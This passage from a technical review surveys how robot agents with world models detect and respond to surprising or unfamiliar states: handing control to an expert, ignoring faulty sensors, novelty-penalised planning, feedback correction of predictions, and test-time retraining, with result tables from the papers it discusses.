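The experiments covered a racing game, a 3D maze and the simulated HalfCheetah. Two earlier methods, Lazy-DAgger and Ensemble-DAgger, compare the policy's action with the action the expert would take. Lazy-DAgger's original design estimates the difference with a trained classifier, but in the versions used in these experiments, both methods need an action from the expert at every step. RND needs only the current state. These are the total numbers of handovers, with a program playing the expert:

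| Method | Racing game | HalfCheetah | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND-DAgger | 368 | 708 | 1,214 |
| Lazy-DAgger | 3,437 | 312 | 1,238 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 2,785 | 1,452 | 2,871 |

Biré and colleagues describe RND-DAgger and Lazy-DAgger as similar on HalfCheetah, but RND-DAgger needed more than twice as many handovers there. The large reduction in handovers in the racing game did not reduce the expert's total work, because each round of training continued until the expert had supplied a set number of actions. Fewer handovers therefore meant longer ones. Longer turns are still more practical for a human player, who can do little in a tenth of a second of driving.

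The expert's actions then become training data for the policy. The success rates in the paper, such as 72% in the maze compared with 63% for Ensemble-DAgger, come from retrained policies, so they do not measure how well a frozen policy does with an expert standing by. The places where the alarm went off are more relevant to a frozen policy. In the racing game, it mostly went off at the hard parts of the track, including an obstacle just after a ramp, where the car initially struggled. This suggests that unfamiliar states and difficult ones overlapped, although the comparison is visual and both the policy and the detector changed between rounds.

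A frozen detector could also keep the expert in control indefinitely after a lasting change. If the robot moves to a carpeted building and the RND error stays high, the expert never hands back control, even if the policy walks well on carpet. RND-DAgger avoids this by retraining the predictor on the new data. Without retraining, a system would need another rule for ending the intervention, such as a time limit or the expert's own judgement.

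In tests with a human player, RND-DAgger did about as well as a method in which the player watched the car constantly and decided when to step in. It took less of the player's time because nobody had to watch while the policy drove. But the player has to take over at once, which Biré and colleagues acknowledge may be impossible or dangerous in real-time settings. A person cannot take over a walking robot in time if it hits the ground half a second after it first slips.

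### Ignoring the surprising observation

A faulty sensor can cause surprise even when the environment is normal. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, respond to surprise by ignoring the observation that caused it. Their system, WISER, works with world models such as DreamerV3.

WISER, a method for agents with several sensors, measures surprise with the KL score from the same laboratory's earlier novelty detector. When surprise is abnormally high, WISER searches for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise, and the policy acts on that combination. Six sensors have 63 possible combinations, so WISER uses a faster search that ranks the sensors instead of trying every combination. In most cases, the faster search performed about as well as the exhaustive one.

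A missing sensor would itself raise an ordinary world model's surprise, so WISER switches off random sensors during training so that the model learns to work with the remaining ones.

The experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, and Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks that record safety violations. Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted up to five of the car's sensor views with random noise, glare, flicker or delay, always leaving at least one intact. As more sensors failed, the ordinary agent's score often fell to zero or below, while WISER's declined only mildly, though delay hurt every method. WISER also did better than an agent that trained with missing sensors but could not choose which ones to switch off. This comparison is the most informative because it suggests that choosing the right sensors helped, not just the change in training.

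An agent with only one sensor can't switch to another, so WISER relies on its world model's predictions when an image is unusable. It reconstructs each image without using history and measures the average error. If the error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the agent discards the image and acts on the predicted state. Otherwise, it uses a cleaned-up version of the image. When usable images return, the system realigns its memory with them.

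Five standard deviations is a cautious limit, because at most 4% of normal images can exceed it, whatever the distribution of the errors. In a four-lane driving task, this method scored higher under every kind of noise tested than the ordinary agent, a standard image filter and a world model designed to ignore irrelevant detail. Corrupting a larger share of the images did more harm than corrupting each image more heavily, which makes sense because a longer run of bad images makes the agent rely on its predictions for longer.

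Those predictions drift as errors accumulate. If each imagined step adds a 1 cm error to the robot's position, the total error after 40 steps is typically about 6 cm if the errors are independent, but 40 cm if they are all in the same direction. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that while the policy ignores the sensor and relies on these predictions, it could do something conservative, such as pulling over to a safe stop.

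They also applied the method to Cosmos, a model that generates video. With 75% of the input frames corrupted, the filter raised a combined quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. The filter therefore helps a very different kind of model, but the score measures the look and smoothness of the video, not control.

A surprising observation may be true, and ignoring it can be dangerous. Suppose a child runs into the road and appears only in the car's front camera. The front camera's image now differs from the model's prediction and the rear camera's does not, so the least surprising combination of sensors may be one that excludes the front camera. The rule that protects the car from glare would then make it ignore the child. With a single sensor, a lasting change such as heavy snow could keep the agent driving on predictions of a road without snow.

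According to its web page, *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* covers a narrower problem, in which the observations become unreliable while the high-level task stays the same. The reported tests therefore corrupt the sensors but don't change the road or traffic. WISER can be told to keep certain sensors, which would stop it from discarding the front camera but would also leave the car exposed to glare in that camera. A safer rule might check other evidence before discarding a sensor, such as whether readings from a second sensor covering the same area are also unexpected.

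### Planning to stay on familiar ground

The responses so far begin after something surprising has happened. An agent that plans with a world model can also avoid plans that lead somewhere unfamiliar. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add a novelty detector to the planner for this purpose. They train an autoencoder on the same encoded images as the world model, then use its reconstruction error to score every state in a proposed plan. The cost of a plan is

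L = L_goal + w Σᵢ Lᵢ

where L_goal is the distance between the predicted final state and the goal, Lᵢ is the reconstruction error of the i-th predicted state, and w sets the weight of novelty.

Suppose a planner minimizes the predicted final distance from the goal plus w times the total reconstruction error along the route. One plan stays in familiar states, with a total error of 2, and is predicted to end 4 units from the goal. Another is predicted to end 1 unit from the goal but passes through unfamiliar states, with a total error of 20. With w = 0.1, the sums are 4.2 and 3.0, so the planner takes the unfamiliar route. With w = 0.25, they are 4.5 and 6.0, so it takes the familiar one.

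Jing and Boularias tested the planner on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm rearranges small particles, a rope or a piece of cloth. They deliberately used little training data so that the world model would have gaps. The table gives the distance between the final arrangement and the goal, averaged over five scenes, so lower is better:

| Task | w = 0 (ordinary planner) | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
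|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

At a weight of 0.25, the penalty cut the distance by 7% for particles, 18% for rope and 42% for cloth, compared with the same planner and world model without it. The paper's headline result for rope uses the best weight for that task, which an engineer would not know in advance. The cloth results rise and fall irregularly as the weight grows, which suggests five scenes are too few to measure the effect precisely.

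The penalty helps when the agent itself moves into unfamiliar states, but it can't detect changed dynamics. A world model that doesn't account for ice still predicts normal footholds there. The autoencoder reconstructs those predictions with little error, so the plan gets a low novelty penalty. If new wallpaper makes every state look unfamiliar, all plans get a similar penalty and their ranking hardly changes.

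Jing and Boularias also acknowledge that the method is biased against states the model has not seen. If the flag has moved to a corridor the robot never entered in training, a large enough weight will keep the robot out of it.

*SCALE* (2024) uses the same idea to help a robot recover when it gets lost. It predicts where different actions would lead, scores the novelty of the predicted states with RND, and carries out the plan with the lowest score, which amounts to reversing the sign of the exploration bonus. In the paper's demonstration, the robot returned to familiar places and then reached its goal without human help.

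### Correcting predictions with fixed weights

Cautious responses accept slower or less ambitious performance because the robot has not identified what changed. A robot that instead estimates the change and continues its task is adapting, even if no weights change. The risk is different, because a robot that compensates for the wrong fault may walk into a wall, whereas crouching unnecessarily loses time.

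An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, use past prediction errors to correct the next prediction. Their system keeps a running estimate z̄ of where the robot should be and compares it with the observed state z. The difference e = z − z̄, multiplied by a gain l, is added to the model's predicted rate of change. If the model's rate is wrong by a constant amount Δ, and time is measured in steps, the difference develops as

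e_{t+1} = (1 − l)e_t + Δ

The value of e settles at Δ/l, so the correction le settles at exactly Δ and cancels the error. Suppose carpet shortens every step by 2 cm and l = 0.5. The prediction is wrong by 2 cm on the first step, 1 cm on the second and 0.5 cm on the third. This correction needs no alarm or threshold. After a brief push, however, it would take a few steps to fade, even though the error would already be gone.

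The corrected predictions guide a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by repeatedly refining random numbers. At each step, the system nudges the actions towards those whose predicted outcome resembles a state from an expert demonstration. It gives more weight to features that the robot's actions can influence.

On seven simulated tasks with changes such as different starting positions, lighting or object layouts, the policy alone had an average success rate of 40%. Guidance from an uncorrected world model raised this to 43%, and adding both the feedback and the new weighting of features raised it to 52%. Because the two were added together, these averages do not show how much the feedback alone contributed. An and colleagues report that the feedback reduced prediction error by up to 76%.

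ACTUS looks for one kind of change, in which the robot's motors do not carry out the commands they receive. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a fault as a transformation T that turns every command u into a different movement Tu. For planar movements, T can rotate, stretch, shrink or skew the command. The system uses the frozen world model to make predictions under different transformations and finds the transformation that best explains what happened. After an alarm, it sends T⁻¹a whenever the planner chooses action a. If a slipped joint turns every movement 20 degrees to the left, ACTUS rotates each command 20 degrees to the right.

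The alarm in ACTUS uses only the part of the prediction error that points in a direction a faulty command could produce. The total error can fall when a motor weakens, because the robot moves less and a world model often makes smaller errors on smaller movements. Across 254 simulated faults, using only that part raised the AUROC by up to 0.38 over the total error.

Correcting the commands raised the success rate from 65% to 86% on Push-T and from 38% to 43% on a harder task with a cube. Li and colleagues also ran a planner that was given the true fault when ACTUS started correcting, and it did no better than ACTUS. Errors in estimating the fault therefore did not explain the remaining loss in performance, which came from the delay before the alarm and from limits on the commands. If a motor is at half strength, for example, the controller can't compensate by doubling a command that is already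 at its maximum.

Separating the causes this way is close to the comparison with an ideal trigger that a fair test needs. Telling a planner the true fault from the start shows how much success an instant alarm could recover. Telling it the fault only when the alarm is raised shows how much success better estimation of the fault could add.

On a real robot arm, the experimenters introduced an offset at the base joint that the joint's own sensor could not detect. ACTUS reduced the error in reaching a target from about 36 mm to between 3 and 5.5 mm. ACTUS would help the robot on the frozen pond less, because that robot's foot slides even when the command is executed correctly. An engineer has to anticipate the kind of change, but not its size or direction.

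### Letting the error trigger retraining

If no fixed correction fits the change, the system can update its weights. Domberg and Schildbach's 2026 system does this when an error passes its threshold, and their tests on a model car show that the choice of error matters. With socks on its rear wheels, the car sometimes spun out in corners and its reward fell by about 20%. The prediction error averaged over all sensor readings barely moved, and only the error for the car's rate of turning showed a clear peak. An alarm based on the average observation error alone might have missed a change that harmed the policy. Partly for this reason, the system also monitors errors in predicted reward.

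After fine-tuning, the car drove slightly more slowly to keep its wheels from slipping. A temporary speed limit, triggered by the right alarm, could have had the same effect immediately. In one run with the damaged quadruped, training never settled and the system ended the attempt. A robot in that position needs a safe response that doesn't depend on learning.

Retraining can also bring back the exploration bonus. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) trains predictors of a world model's errors and uses them as curiosity rewards, so the agent collects data where the model is weak. The paper reports adapting a model to entirely new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories. To collect this data, the agent has to seek out surprising situations, which a cautious robot should avoid.

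In *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated what such updates change, using AdaJEPA, which updates a world model after every short sequence of actions and restores the original weights at the end of each attempt. The task was to push an object to a target. They tried nine different action sequences from the same simulator state, which let them divide the model's error into an offset that all the actions shared and a part that depended on the action.

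The shared offset causes errors even though it doesn't change the differences between actions, because the planner compares each prediction with a fixed goal. If the model places every outcome 3 cm too far to the right, the planner stops when the predicted position matches the goal, and the object ends up 3 cm to the left of the goal.

They then tested planners with different corrections. The second row uses a version of AdaJEPA that updates only the part of the model that makes predictions:

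| World model used by the planner | Success with a familiar shape | Success with a new shape |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 48.7% | 24.7% |
| Weights updated during the attempt | 82.7% | 47.3% |
| Original weights, plus the shared shift that the updates produced | 76.7% | 48.0% |
| Original weights, minus the average recent error | 72.0% | 40.7% |
| Original weights, minus the average error from the end of the previous attempt | 45.3% | 16.0% |

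Adding the shared shift to the original model recovered 91% of the benefit of updating the weights, but calculating the shift still required an updated copy of the model. The correction in the next row used only an average of recent errors, with no training, and recovered about 70% of the benefit. A model with fixed weights could therefore achieve much of what retraining did in this task. This applies to agents that plan with the model. If a robot's policy never uses the model's predictions, correcting them would quiet the alarm but would not make the robot walk more safely.

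The last row shows that a correction can do harm if it is kept too long. Using the average error from one attempt to correct the next worked worse than no correction, because the two attempts usually passed through different states. Niu and colleagues therefore combine a fast learner, which they reset after each attempt, with a slow one that keeps what recurs over many attempts. After 100 earlier attempts, this combination succeeded 86.7% of the time with the familiar shape and 77.3% with the new one.
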